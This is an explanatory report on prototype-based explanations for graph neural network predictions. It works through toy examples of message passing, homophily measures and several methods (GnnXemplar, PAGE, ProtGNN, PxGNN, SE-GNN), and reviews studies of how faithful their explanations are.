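# Prototype-based explanations of graph neural network predictions: how representative nodes are chosen and what they show

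## How a graph neural network classifies a node

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about data in the form of a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Engineers use GNNs to predict what proteins do, profile users and detect fraud. Like other neural networks, a GNN computes each prediction through a long calculation over learned numbers, and a person can learn very little about the reasons for a prediction from reading those numbers. One remedy is to explain the model with prototypes, a few nodes that represent the many others in the same class. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) did this on graphs of up to 169,343 nodes, and used a language model to write a rule for each chosen node. What prototypes can show depends on how the network assigns a class to a node.

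Node classification is the task of predicting a label for each node of a graph when only some labels are known. In a citation network, for example, each node is a scientific paper, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Each paper also has features, a list of numbers that describe it apart from its links. In Cora, a standard test graph of computer-science papers, 1,433 numbers record which words occur in each paper. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used a version of Cora with 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven subjects as labels. They gave their network the words and links of all the papers, but the correct subjects of only 140, 20 for each subject, and tested it on 1,000 others.

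### One round of message passing

Most GNNs work by message passing. In each round the network computes a new vector (a list of numbers) for every node from the node's current vector and those of its neighbours. The simplest way to combine them is to average. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write Kipf and Welling's network in roughly this form:

new vector of a node = ReLU( W × average of the current vectors of the node and its neighbours )

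Here W is a table of weights that training adjusts, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Kipf and Welling's own rule is slightly different because it scales each neighbour's contribution according to how many links each of the two nodes has. Before the first round, a node's vector is its features.

Suppose there are four papers, A, B, C and D, and two features: whether a paper contains the word "backpropagation" and whether it contains "chromosome". A and B contain "backpropagation", D contains "chromosome", and C contains neither. The links are A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, let W leave every vector unchanged. No number in the example is negative, so ReLU changes nothing either.

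C has three neighbours, so its new vector is the average of its own vector, (0, 0), and theirs, (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is (0.5, 0.25). D's only neighbour is C, so its new vector is the average of (0, 1) and (0, 0), which is (0, 0.5). The new vectors for A and B are both (0.67, 0). These vectors are called node embeddings, and a GNN computes them from each node's features and its surroundings in the graph. Real embeddings are longer, and most of the networks that Armgaan and colleagues explained use 64 numbers per node.

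A final linear layer turns the embedding into a class. For each class, the layer has one weight per position in the embedding, and the class's score is the weighted sum of the embedding's values. Suppose training produces the weights 2 and −1 for "neural networks", and −1 and 2 for "genetic algorithms".

| Paper | Features | Embedding after one round | Score: neural networks | Score: genetic algorithms | Predicted class |
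|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) | 1.33 | −0.67 | neural networks |
| B | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) | 1.33 | −0.67 | neural networks |
| C | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0 | neural networks |
| D | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1 | genetic algorithms |

A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, which for C are 68 per cent for neural networks and 32 per cent for genetic algorithms. Training compares these probabilities with the known labels and adjusts all the network's weights to reduce the error.

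C contains neither word, so a classifier that looked only at features would have no basis for classifying it. The network puts C under neural networks because two of its three neighbours mention backpropagation.

### The computation tree

Averaging the new vectors in a second round changes A's embedding to (0.61, 0.08). The 0.08 comes from D, the only paper with the word "chromosome". A and D are not linked, but D's feature entered C's vector in the first round and A's in the second. After L rounds, an embedding depends only on nodes at most L links, or hops, away. This limit holds for ordinary message passing. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists exceptions, including designs that rewire the graph or add a global node. Each round is one layer of the network, and the GNNs that Armgaan and colleagues explained have two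 or three layers.

The computation tree describes this dependence exactly. *Bonsai* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2025) builds the tree by listing every path of length L that starts at the node, including paths that revisit nodes, and merging their shared beginnings. With two rounds, the tree for D has D at the root, C below it, and A, B and D below C. D appears again because its features pass to C and back.

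The embedding depends only on this tree and the features of the nodes in it. The network applies the same weights everywhere, so two nodes with identical trees and features get identical embeddings, even if they are far apart and their surroundings have different shapes. For example, a graph might contain a triangle of three linked papers and a separate ring of six, with the same words in all nine. Each paper has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on to any depth. Message passing therefore gives all nine the same embedding, although a paper in the triangle has two other papers within two hops and a paper in the ring has four.

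Two nodes with different surroundings can still have the same embedding. Xu and colleagues show that a network which averages over neighbours gives the same result for a node with one neighbour of each of two kinds as for a node with two of each, because an average preserves the proportions of each kind but not the counts. Adding the vectors up can preserve the counts. The loss matters less in a citation network, where node features are rich and seldom repeat, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason averaging works well for classifying articles.

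### Homophilous and heterophilous graphs

Averaging helped classify C because linked papers in the example mostly share a subject. Such a graph is called homophilous, while a heterophilous graph is one where most links join nodes of different classes. In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) give the examples of fraudsters, who often transact with honest users, and dating networks, where most links join people of opposite genders.

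The usual measure, edge homophily, is the share of links whose two ends have the same class. If the predictions in the table are all correct, the four-paper graph scores 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The number can mislead when one class is much larger than the others, since most links will then join two of its members whatever the pattern. Platonov and colleagues therefore prefer adjusted homophily:

adjusted homophily = (h − e) / (1 − e)

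where h is edge homophily and e is the value to expect by chance, found by taking each class's share of all link ends, squaring it and adding up the squares. In the example seven of the eight link ends belong to neural-network papers, so e is 0.78 and the adjusted score is −0.14. By this measure the little graph is not homophilous at all.

Something similar happens in Questions, a real graph of users of a question-answering site. Its edge homophily is 0.84, but 97 per cent of the users belong to one class and the adjusted score is 0.02. Armgaan and colleagues count Questions among their heterophilous test graphs, together with Minesweeper, a synthetic grid modelled on the computer game (0.68 before adjustment, 0.01 after), although most links in both graphs join nodes of the same class. Any single homophily score is also an average over the whole graph, and Navuluru and colleagues point out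 that one graph routinely contains both homophilous and heterophilous neighbourhoods.

Platonov and colleagues found that ordinary GNNs can do well on heterophilous graphs, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. On a graph made from the words of a Wikipedia article, where the class is a word's grammatical role and only 5 per cent of links join words of the same class, a network with no access to the links reached 66 per cent accuracy. GraphSAGE, a standard GNN that keeps a node's own vector separate from the average of its neighbours', reached 86 per cent. Links between nodes of different classes can also be informative, provided there is some regularity in which classes are linked. Explaining a GNN trained on such a graph therefore requires describing the mix of neighbours that goes with a class, without assuming that neighbours belong to the same class.

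### Local, global and post-hoc explanations

A local explanation accounts for one prediction. For paper C, the explanation might be its links to A and B, because without them C's embedding would be (0, 0.5), the average of its own vector and D's, and the predicted class would change to genetic algorithms. This explains the prediction for C well but may not help explain the prediction for any other paper.

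A global explanation describes how the model treats a whole class. For the toy network, it could be that the model classifies a paper as neural networks if the paper contains "backpropagation" or if most of its neighbours do. This rule fits all four papers but might not fit a fifth. Local methods are much more developed than global ones. *GRAPHTRAIL* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) found that the vast majority of published GNN explainers deal with single instances.

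Both examples are also post-hoc explanations, meaning that they explain a finished model without changing it. The alternative is to design a GNN that produces an explanation with each prediction. A post-hoc method can work on a network already in use, but its explanation is separate from the model and needs to be checked against it.

### Why repeated subgraphs suit molecules and not citation networks

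Until recently, most global explainers for GNNs looked for motifs, small subgraphs that recur in the graphs of one class. They were built for networks that label whole graphs rather than nodes, and the typical graph was a molecule. Motifs suit molecules because these graphs are small and their node features are categories, such as the type of atom. In three of the chemical datasets that Xu and colleagues used, the average graph has between 18 and 30 nodes. A nitro group, one nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens, is the same subgraph in every molecule that has one, so the finding that a network responds to nitro groups is short and a chemist can check it.

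It is hard to define a repeated subgraph in a citation network. Two subgraphs match only if their links correspond and the corresponding nodes have equal features, but two papers almost never contain exactly the same words, and their neighbours would have to match too. In other graphs, each node's features are an average of word vectors, with hundreds of decimal numbers, so exact equality is not a useful test.

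The search also takes a lot of computation. Deciding whether one graph occurs inside another is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. There can also be a huge number of candidates, since a graph of n nodes can have up to 2ⁿ subgraphs. That is about a billion for a 30-atom molecule and a number with 816 digits for Cora. GraphTrail, proposed by Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, avoids much of this work by considering only computation trees. There is one tree per node, and a computer can compare trees in time proportional to their size. But the trees still have to match exactly. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues left GraphTrail out of their comparison because it handles only discrete node labels.

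Even a motif that has been found might be too big to look at. The number of nodes within L hops grows roughly as the average number of links per node raised to the power L. In ogbn-products, a large graph of items that shoppers buy together, *Sparse Decomposition of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports averages of about 52 neighbours at one hop and 3,900 at two. Growth varies a good deal between graphs. In a network of businesses described in *No Data Is Not No Risk* (2026), the median neighbourhood has 6 nodes at one hop, 122 at two and 3,029 at three. Cora has about four links per paper, so the same rough formula gives 16 papers at two hops. A person could take in a drawing of that size, and the difficulty on Cora comes instead from the 1,433 word features.

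Armgaan, Jain and colleagues tried three existing global explainers on eight node-classification graphs. To adapt the task, they extracted each node's neighborhood and treated it as a separate graph. Of the 24 combinations, 14 produced nothing that could be scored because the program ran out of memory, found no formula, or returned subgraphs that no one could match against continuous features. This is fair evidence that the older tools do not transfer to node classification, though they were not designed for this task and the people who adapted them were proposing a rival method. The rarity of exactly repeated subgraphs cannot explain every failure. One of the eight graphs, BA-Shapes, is synthetic, has no features, and contains 80 copies of a five-node "house". All three explainers ran on it, but none agreed with the network on more than half of the test nodes.

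GnnXemplar looks for nodes whose embeddings lie close together instead of requiring exact repeats. It chooses as its examples the nodes that are among the nearest neighbours of many others.

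## What counts as a prototype, and whether the model uses it

A prototype is any example, real or constructed, offered as typical of how a model treats a class. GnnXemplar's prototypes are nodes that it chooses after the network is trained, so the choice does not affect the network's predictions. Other researchers have built networks that classify each input by comparing it with prototypes. Some of them hold that explanations from such a network are necessarily faithful, meaning that they state what the prediction actually depends on.

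### Four kinds of prototype

The simplest prototype is an actual training node, which this report calls an exemplar. A person can look up its features and links. In the four-paper graph, paper A could be the exemplar for neural networks.

Another way to find a typical node is to start from a cluster centre, the average of a group of embeddings. In the toy network, the three papers in the neural networks class have embeddings (0.67, 0), (0.67, 0) and (0.5, 0.25) after one round, which average to (0.61, 0.08). No paper has that embedding, so the usual approach is to show the node nearest to the centre. Here A and B tie at a distance of 0.10, and C is 0.20 away. The method can go wrong when a class consists of two separate groups, because the centre may fall between them and the nearest node may be typical of neither.

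A learned prototype is a vector of the same length as an embedding, and training adjusts it along with the network's weights. Because training positions it to best serve the training objective, it may not match the embedding of any real node. To display it, a method has to find a real node or subgraph whose embedding is nearby.

A constructed graph is one that an algorithm builds so that the network gives it a high probability for some class. It may not occur in the data, but it can still help show what the network relies on. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) constructed graphs for a network that recognises shapes. Some only partly matched the true shape, which suggested that the network relied on an incomplete cue. When the researchers tested this with misleading graphs that contained the suspected patterns, the network wrongly classified a large portion of them as a shape called "House-X". Real members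 of the class could not have shown this so clearly because they contain the whole shape.

Constructed graphs can also differ greatly from the data. Hu, Fan and Li (2026), in *DGPExplainer*, adapted an older generator, XGNN. For one class it ended with an empty graph, because the network gave that class its highest probability when the graph was empty. They consider this a defect of the generator. The result is still true of the network, but it helps little in understanding how the network classifies real graphs.

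### Influential examples, counterfactuals and criticisms

An influential training example is one whose removal would change the trained model. It need not be typical. If 15 of the 20 labelled papers for a subject in Cora had almost the same embedding, any of the 15 would make a good prototype, but removing one would probably change little because 14 similar papers would remain. A mislabelled paper might shift the weights more and resemble nothing else in its class.

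A counterfactual explanation is a minimal change to the input that changes the prediction. For paper C, that change is deleting its links to both A and B. Deleting only one leaves the scores for the two classes tied at 0.33. A counterfactual shows where the boundary between classes is for one node, while a good prototype is usually well inside its class.

A criticism is an example that the chosen prototypes represent badly. If A is the only prototype for the neural networks class, C is an obvious criticism, since it does not contain the word "backpropagation" and gets its class from its neighbours. Someone who saw only A might conclude that the model only checks for that word.

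### Exemplar theory and prototype theory

Armgaan and colleagues connect GnnXemplar with exemplar theory, a psychological account of how people categorize things, and cite Medin and Schaffer's *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978). Medin and Schaffer proposed that people classify a new case by comparing it with the instances they remember. Their model calculates the similarity of two cases by multiplying one number per feature, which is 1 if the cases agree on the feature and between 0 and 1 if they differ. The probability of choosing a category is the new case's total similarity to the remembered members of that category, divided by its total similarity to the remembered members of all categories. In the rival account, prototype theory, people compare the new case with a summary of each category, such as its average or most typical member.

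One of their experiments separates the two accounts. Each digit below stands for one feature of a drawing.

| Category | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111 |
| B | 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000 |

The most typical member of A would be 1111. The drawing 1110 matches it on three features and 1010 on two, so prototype theory predicts that people will find 1110 easier to learn. But 1010 differs by one feature from two other members of A and no member of B, while 1110 differs by one feature from one other member of A and two members of B. If every mismatch counts as 0.2, Medin and Schaffer's formula gives a probability of 0.92 that 1010 will be put in A and 0.76 that 1110 will. Participants made fewer errors on 1010, as exemplar theory predicts.

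Nosofsky (1986) extended the model to features that vary continuously and let people pay more attention to some features than to others. Without the adjustment for bias towards a category, the formula is:

probability of category A = (sum of e^(−c·d) over stored members of A) / (sum of e^(−c·d) over all stored members)

where d is the distance from the new case to a stored one and c sets how quickly similarity fades.

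Both models add up similarity over all stored instances, typical or not. An explanation that keeps a few nodes to stand for the rest is closer to prototype theory, although the nodes are real and a class can have several. The 1978 result weighs mildly against such a selection, because the exemplar model did better by keeping the atypical members that a summary loses. The citation can support the idea that people find it natural to reason from examples, but it has no bearing on how a GNN classifies nodes.

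### PAGE

*PAGE* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2022) explains networks that label whole graphs. Such a network combines its node embeddings into one embedding for the graph, typically by adding or averaging them. To explain a class, PAGE collects the training graphs that the network assigns to that class and clusters their embeddings. From each cluster it then takes the k graphs nearest to the centre, using a distance that accounts for the cluster's shape.

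The second phase looks for a pattern that these k graphs share. PAGE takes one node from each graph, multiplies their embeddings position by position and adds up the products. If papers A, B and C came from three different graphs, their score would be 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 × 0.25, or 0.22. With D in C's place, the score would be 0. After some normalising, PAGE gathers high-scoring sets of nodes until they form a subgraph in each of the k graphs. It runs these subgraphs through the network and keeps the one with the highest probability for the class. It repeats the search several times, and the best subgraph overall becomes the cluster's prototype. The prototype is therefore a piece of a real training graph, unlike the graphs that XGNN constructs.

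The clustering assumes that graphs with nearby embeddings share a pattern. Shin and colleagues prove something close to the converse, that under a suitable GNN two graphs with the same mix of node neighbourhoods get the same embedding. As an example supporting the assumption itself, they trained a network to detect house-shaped subgraphs in synthetic graphs. Graphs with one house and graphs with two had the same label, but their embeddings formed separate clusters.

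PAGE also requires users to specify in advance how many patterns to expect in each class, which they may not know for a new dataset. To shorten the search, it can discard any set of nodes whose features are not identical. This works for atoms, but on a citation network it would discard almost every set.

### DGPExplainer

Hu and colleagues explain networks that classify graphs which change over time. Each input is a series of snapshots, and the explanation for a class is a series of small graphs. DGPExplainer produces it in four steps:

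1. Existing methods for explaining single predictions pick out the snapshots that matter most to each prediction, and the links that matter most within them.
2. A second network learns to reproduce the original network's predictions from these reduced snapshots. It has a few learned prototype vectors and assigns each connected piece of a snapshot to one of them. A snapshot thus becomes a list of ones and zeros that records which prototypes are present.
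3. A sequence model learns how these lists follow one another in each class, and generates new series.
4. For each prototype in a generated series, DGPExplainer substitutes the real piece of graph with the nearest embedding. It runs several such series through the original network and keeps the one whose prediction best fits the class.

The prototype vectors belong to the second network. Two networks can make the same predictions in different ways, so the original network directly influences only the first and last steps.

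Hu and colleagues tested DGPExplainer on 1,000 synthetic series in which the class depends on the order of three shapes (a wheel, a house and a grid). The original network was 96 per cent accurate. Over ten runs, it assigned 93 per cent of DGPExplainer's explanations to the intended class, against 79 per cent for an adapted GNNInterpreter and 47 per cent for an adapted XGNN. DGPExplainer's high score is partly a result of its last step, which selects explanations by much the same test.

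The comparison with the true sequences is more informative, because the selection did not use them. With partial credit for partly correct sequences, 93 per cent of the explanations' content was right, but the explanations recovered only 62 per cent of the six true sequences. One of the four classes contains three different sequences, and each explanation can show only one, so any method limited to one explanation per class could recover at most four of the six, or 67 per cent. That limit accounts for almost all of the shortfall.

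Real data has no known correct explanation to compare against. Hu and colleagues tested a network that classified brain scans of people with and without autism with 71 per cent accuracy. They note that the explanation for the autism class has weaker connections around the posterior cingulate cortex, as some earlier studies had reported. This match makes the explanation plausible, but a typical set of scans from autistic people would show the same weakness whether or not the network relied on it.

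### SE-GNN

A network can also use examples to make its predictions. Dai and Wang (2021), in *Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, built SE-GNN, which classifies a node by a vote among the K labelled nodes most similar to it. Similarity is the average of two scores. The first compares the embeddings of the two nodes. The second compares the links within two hops of each: for every link around the node to be classified, SE-GNN finds the most similar link around the labelled node, and then averages these best matches. The vote works as follows:

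weight of labelled node i = exp(sᵢ/τ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ/τ) over the K nearest labelled nodes)

probability of a class = sum of the weights of those K nodes that have its label

Here sᵢ is the similarity of labelled node i, and τ is a constant that Dai and Wang set to 1.

Suppose A, B and D have labels and C does not. For simplicity, this example ignores the links and defines similarity as minus the distance between embeddings. C is 0.30 from both A and B and 0.56 from D, so their weights are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28, and the class "neural networks" gets 72 per cent of the vote. With this definition of similarity, the vote is exactly Nosofsky's formula if K is large enough to include every labelled node. SE-GNN is therefore much closer to exemplar theory than GnnXemplar is.

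With voting, SE-GNN was about as accurate as Kipf and Welling's network. It scored 80.4 per cent against 80.8 on Cora, and 80.0 against 78.4 on Pubmed, a larger citation network.

A person who sees only the two or three nearest labelled papers sees a small part of what decided the prediction. Dai and Wang chose K, the number of labelled papers that vote on each prediction, from 25, 40 and 50. The standard version of Cora has only 20 labelled papers per subject, so at least five of the votes always come from papers on other subjects. Pubmed has three classes with 20 labels each, so at K = 50 all but ten of the labelled papers vote on every prediction.

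The link comparison tries to match each link around the new node to one around the labelled node, but ignores any links left over around the labelled node. A paper with one citation can therefore perfectly match a paper with a hundred on this score.

### ProtGNN

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProtGNN*, replaced the labelled nodes with learned vectors, five per class. The network computes an embedding for the input, usually a whole graph, and measures its distance d from every prototype:

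similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

score of a class = weighted sum of the similarities to all prototypes

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The constant ε is small. If it is 0.0001, for example, the similarity is 9.2 at distance 0, 4.6 at 0.1 and 0.7 at 1. Each prototype starts with weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, and training then adjusts these weights.

If the embeddings of A and D were the only prototypes and the weights kept their starting values, C's similarity would be 2.49 to A and 1.44 to D. The class scores would equal these similarities, giving the "neural networks" class a probability of 74 per cent.

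ProtGNN's training penalises wrong predictions, pulls each input towards a prototype of its own class, pushes it away from the prototypes of other classes, and keeps prototypes of the same class apart. Periodically, ProtGNN also replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest subgraph it can find in the training graphs of that class. It searches by pruning nodes from these graphs, trying the more promising prunings more often. Each prototype then corresponds to a real subgraph that can be displayed, but further training moves the prototype away from that subgraph until the next replacement. A variant, ProtGNN+, also marks the part of the input most similar to each prototype.

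### PxGNN

In *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, Dai and Wang (2022) objected that a subgraph cut from the data may not be very representative, and built PxGNN, a model that constructs its prototypes instead. PxGNN uses all four kinds of prototype at some stage. It clusters the embeddings of the graphs in each class and finds the real graph nearest to each centre. The node embeddings of that graph become the starting values of learned vectors, and a generator turns these vectors into a new graph with its own features and links. To keep the new graph close to a real one, PxGNN keeps a link from the starting graph if the generator gives it a weight above 0.2, but adds a new link only if its weight is above 0.8.

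PxGNN then computes an embedding for each constructed graph and classifies an input by the same kind of weighted vote as SE-GNN, taken over the nearest prototypes. To classify a node, it treats the node's surroundings as the input graph.

PxGNN reached 82.0 per cent accuracy on Cora, against 75.2 per cent for a version of ProtGNN that Dai and Wang adapted to classify nodes. They also ran both models' prototypes through a separately trained GNN. Its average confidence in the intended class on Cora was 98 per cent for PxGNN's prototypes and 42 per cent for ProtGNN's. It is less certain that a person would recognise PxGNN's constructed graphs as clear cases of their class, because Dai and Wang compressed the word features into a smaller number of mixtures of words before training on Cora. A constructed "paper" therefore has values for these mixtures and no list of words that anyone could read.

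| Method | What it shows | Where the example comes from | Does the prediction use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnnXemplar | training nodes | selection after training | no |
| PAGE | part of a training graph | graphs near a cluster centre | no |
| DGPExplainer | a series of real subgraphs | vectors learned by a second network | no |
| SE-GNN | labelled nodes | the K most similar to each input | yes |
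| ProtGNN | parts of training graphs | learned vectors, moved to the nearest subgraph | yes, through the vectors |
| PxGNN | constructed graphs | a generator that starts near a cluster centre | yes |

### Are built-in prototypes faithful by construction?

Zhang and colleagues write that ProtGNN's explanations are part of the computation and are "always faithful" to its decisions. This is partly right, because anyone who has the similarity scores and the final weights can recompute ProtGNN's output exactly, and a change in a score changes the output. The same is true of SE-GNN's vote, but not of post-hoc prototypes. The toy network computes C's scores from C's own embedding, and A affects them only because it happens to be C's neighbour.

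However, the score depends on the distance between two embeddings, and that distance alone does not show which features or links made it small. In the worked example, C is closer to A than to D. A person who sees A given as the reason might wrongly assume that C also contains "backpropagation".

ProtGNN, SE-GNN and PxGNN all train the network to place an input near examples of its own class, whatever cue it uses. Closeness to a prototype may then mean little more than that the network has already recognised the class. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the input is a positive review with the phrase "never worry about bored", and a prototype with a high similarity score is "kind of entertainment love to have". The two phrases have no words in common. A reader can see that both are positive, but that is the label the comparison was supposed to explain.

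Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the similarity score can be high even when an image patch looks nothing like the prototype. They studied ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares patches of a picture with learned prototypes using nearly the same formula as ProtGNN. In one experiment, they added noise too faint for a person to notice to correctly classified photographs of birds. The network still classified the birds correctly, but it matched the prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than the real head had received before.

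This noise was designed to deceive the network, and most neural networks are vulnerable to such attacks. The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. They then tested the network on uncompressed photographs of those species, which look almost the same to a person. The similarity scores dropped sharply, and accuracy fell. The network had been relying partly on traces of compression, which nobody could have learned from a picture of the prototype.

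Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that such prototypes are useful in general, and they found that training on altered images makes the scores more robust but somewhat reduces accuracy. They worry more about medical images than about birds, because people notice at once when a bird's head is matched to a stomach, while mistakes in medical images are harder to see. A graph with hundreds of numerical features per node is more like a medical image in this respect.

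Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested graph networks including ProtGNN and a similar model called PIGNN. They measured how often the correctness of a prediction changed when the model received only the subgraph it had given as its explanation, and when it received only the rest of the graph. If the explanation is good, correctness should change rarely in the first test and often in the second. They repeated both tests with random subgraphs of the same size.

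| Model and task | Only the explanation | Only a random subgraph | Explanation removed | Random subgraph removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN, crossing the blood-brain barrier | 14% | 23% | 21% | 20% |
| ProtGNN, molecules that cause mutations | 10% | 18% | 34% | 20% |
| PIGNN, synthetic house or ring | 59% | 50% | 1% | 50% |

ProtGNN's explanations were somewhat better than chance, except that on the first task, removing the parts they identified had no more effect than removing a random piece. PIGNN's explanations were worse. The model classified every test graph correctly but almost never needed the part identified as the explanation.

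These experiments are small. The mutation dataset has 188 molecules and each test used a tenth of them, so a gap of eight percentage points is one or two molecules per run. The tasks all involved whole graphs rather than node classification. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the prediction does follow from the prototypes, as originally claimed, but that the explanation loses faithfulness because translating a prototype back to particular nodes and links is inexact.

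*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) showed that an explanation can score well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another. According to *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), a faithful explanation must be both sufficient (the prediction survives changes to everything else) and necessary (the prediction changes when the explanation does). The paper proves that on some tasks the smallest subgraph that determines the class is not faithful at all by this standard. Suppose a network labels a molecule toxic if it contains a nitro group, and a molecule has two. Either group is enough for the label, so removing one doesn't change it. A prototype with a single nitro group would correctly show what is enough for the label, but not everything the network responds to in that molecule.

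A more serious failure can occur in related models that first select a subgraph as the explanation and then classify from that subgraph alone. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, describe a task in which a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. The part of the model that selects the explanation can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on only the violet node if there are more blue nodes and only the green node otherwise. The part that classifies can then predict the label from that node's colour. The model classifies every graph correctly, but its explanation contains neither the red nor the blue nodes that determine the label.

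The researchers proved that five published models can reach the best possible accuracy in this way. They also deliberately trained three models on four datasets to give irrelevant explanations. In 11 of the 12 cases, the models gave almost exactly the planted explanations, and accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points. Existing measures of faithfulness often failed to detect the planted explanations. On the coloured graphs, a common measure, which deletes everything outside the explanation, rejected between 12 and 32 per cent of them, depending on the model. A new measure that tries many kinds of change rejected about half of the planted explanations on the coloured graphs and at least 94 per cent on two of the other datasets.

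Azzolin and colleagues use "SE-GNN" as a name for self-explaining networks in general, but their proof does not cover Dai and Wang's SE-GNN, ProtGNN or PxGNN. Still, ProtGNN has a similar structure, in which one part processes the whole graph and passes a few numbers to a simple final layer. It also has a partial safeguard. When ProtGNN replaces a prototype with the embedding of a real subgraph, it computes that embedding from the subgraph alone, so the subgraph in the picture does produce that embedding. There is no comparable safeguard for the input graph. Two molecules can be the same distance from a prototype, one because it contains the pictured subgraph and the other because of something else associated with the class, and ProtGNN gives both the same similarity score.

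## When two nodes count as similar

GnnXemplar chooses nodes that are among the nearest neighbours of many others. Armgaan and colleagues measure nearness by the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between embeddings, and compare each node only with nodes that the network puts in the same class. They note that other distances are possible. A different distance can change a node's neighbours, so the method may choose different exemplars for the same network.

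### Raw features, untrained embeddings and trained embeddings

The simplest option is to compare raw features. In Cora, the squared distance between two papers is the number of words that appear in only one of them. This comparison ignores the links. In the four-paper graph, C is at distance 1 from A, B and D, because C contains neither word and each of the others contains one.

Gupta and colleagues needed a distance that takes account of links but does not require a trained network. Their method, Bonsai, shrinks a graph before training, so that training a GNN on it costs less. They used a Weisfeiler-Lehman embedding, named after a test that compares graphs by repeatedly relabelling each node according to its own label and its neighbours' labels. It starts from the node's features, and each round applies this formula:

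new vector of a node = ½ × (its current vector + the average of its neighbours' current vectors)

The formula has no weights to train. After two rounds, a quarter of a node's vector comes from its own features, half from the average of its neighbours, and a quarter from the average of its neighbours' neighbours. These proportions are the same for every task, and every feature counts equally.

After one round, A's vector is (0.75, 0), C's is (0.33, 0.17) and D's is (0, 0.5). C is now slightly closer to A than to D.

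| Where distance is measured | C to A | C to D |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman embedding, one round | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Toy network's embedding | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The toy network's message-passing weights leave every vector unchanged, so its embedding differs from the Weisfeiler-Lehman one only in how much a node's own vector counts. Training a real network also adjusts those weights, which can enlarge the features that help predict the labels and shrink the rest.

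Of the three, only distances in the trained embedding can reveal anything about the model. Suppose one network learns to predict the subject of each paper in Cora and another learns to predict its year. The distances in raw features and in the Weisfeiler-Lehman embedding are the same for both networks. Exemplars chosen using these distances might describe the papers well, but the choice could depend on the networks only through the classes they predict. *WILTing Trees* (Negishi, Gärtner and Welke, 2025) gives a similar example with molecules, in which a network trained to predict toxicity will have different embedding distances from one trained to predict solubility.

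### How well the untrained distance predicts the trained one

Since identical computation trees give identical embeddings, Gupta and colleagues proposed that similar trees give similar embeddings, whatever message-passing design the network uses. They tested this on three designs. For all pairs of nodes whose Weisfeiler-Lehman distance was below a threshold, they correlated that distance with the distance between the nodes' trained embeddings. The correlation grew stronger as they lowered the threshold.

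This is good evidence for close pairs, which are the ones that matter for nearest neighbours. Narrowing the range of a variable usually weakens a correlation, but here the correlation became stronger. However, Bonsai and GnnXemplar both use a node's five nearest neighbours, and two distances can correlate well over all close pairs but still disagree about which five nodes are nearest to a particular node.

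The proposal also has exceptions, because the formula averages over neighbours and so ignores how many there are. A network that adds up the neighbours' vectors can therefore give very different embeddings to two papers that the formula treats as identical.

Gupta and colleagues also compared Weisfeiler-Lehman similarity with training gradients. The gradient for a training node measures how the error on that node changes with each of the network's weights, and training uses it to adjust those weights. Nodes with similar gradients have similar effects on training, so Bonsai can keep one and drop the others.

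| Graph | Correlation with training gradients | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.74 | 55% |
| Citeseer (citations) | 0.83 | 69% |
| Pubmed (citations) | 0.38 | 14% |
| Reddit (online posts) | 0.42 | 18% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. All four correlations are statistically significant, but on Pubmed and Reddit, the two largest graphs, the untrained distance accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. The Pubmed correlation of 0.38 is also imprecise. Under the usual test, its p-value of 0.02 implies only 35 to 40 observations, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

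Negishi and colleagues studied what training does to embedding distances in networks that make predictions about whole graphs. For each graph, they found the k graphs with the nearest embeddings and calculated:

alignment = share of the remaining graphs with a different label − share of the k nearest with a different label

They averaged this alignment over all graphs for each of 48 networks of different designs. Training consistently raised the alignment, and networks with higher alignment tended to be more accurate. At k = 5, the rank correlation between alignment and test accuracy was 0.69 on a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, and 0.50 on a set of enzymes. Training did not consistently bring embedding distances closer to distances based only on the graphs' structure and features, and networks where the two were closer did not tend to perform better.

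This gives a reason to prefer the trained embedding, since training arranges embeddings by label and an untrained distance does not use labels. It supports GnnXemplar less than it appears to, because GnnXemplar compares only nodes with the same predicted class, so a node's neighbours share its predicted label however distance is measured. GnnXemplar needs distances *within* a class to be meaningful, which a measure based on class labels cannot test.

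### Changing the neighbours without changing a prediction

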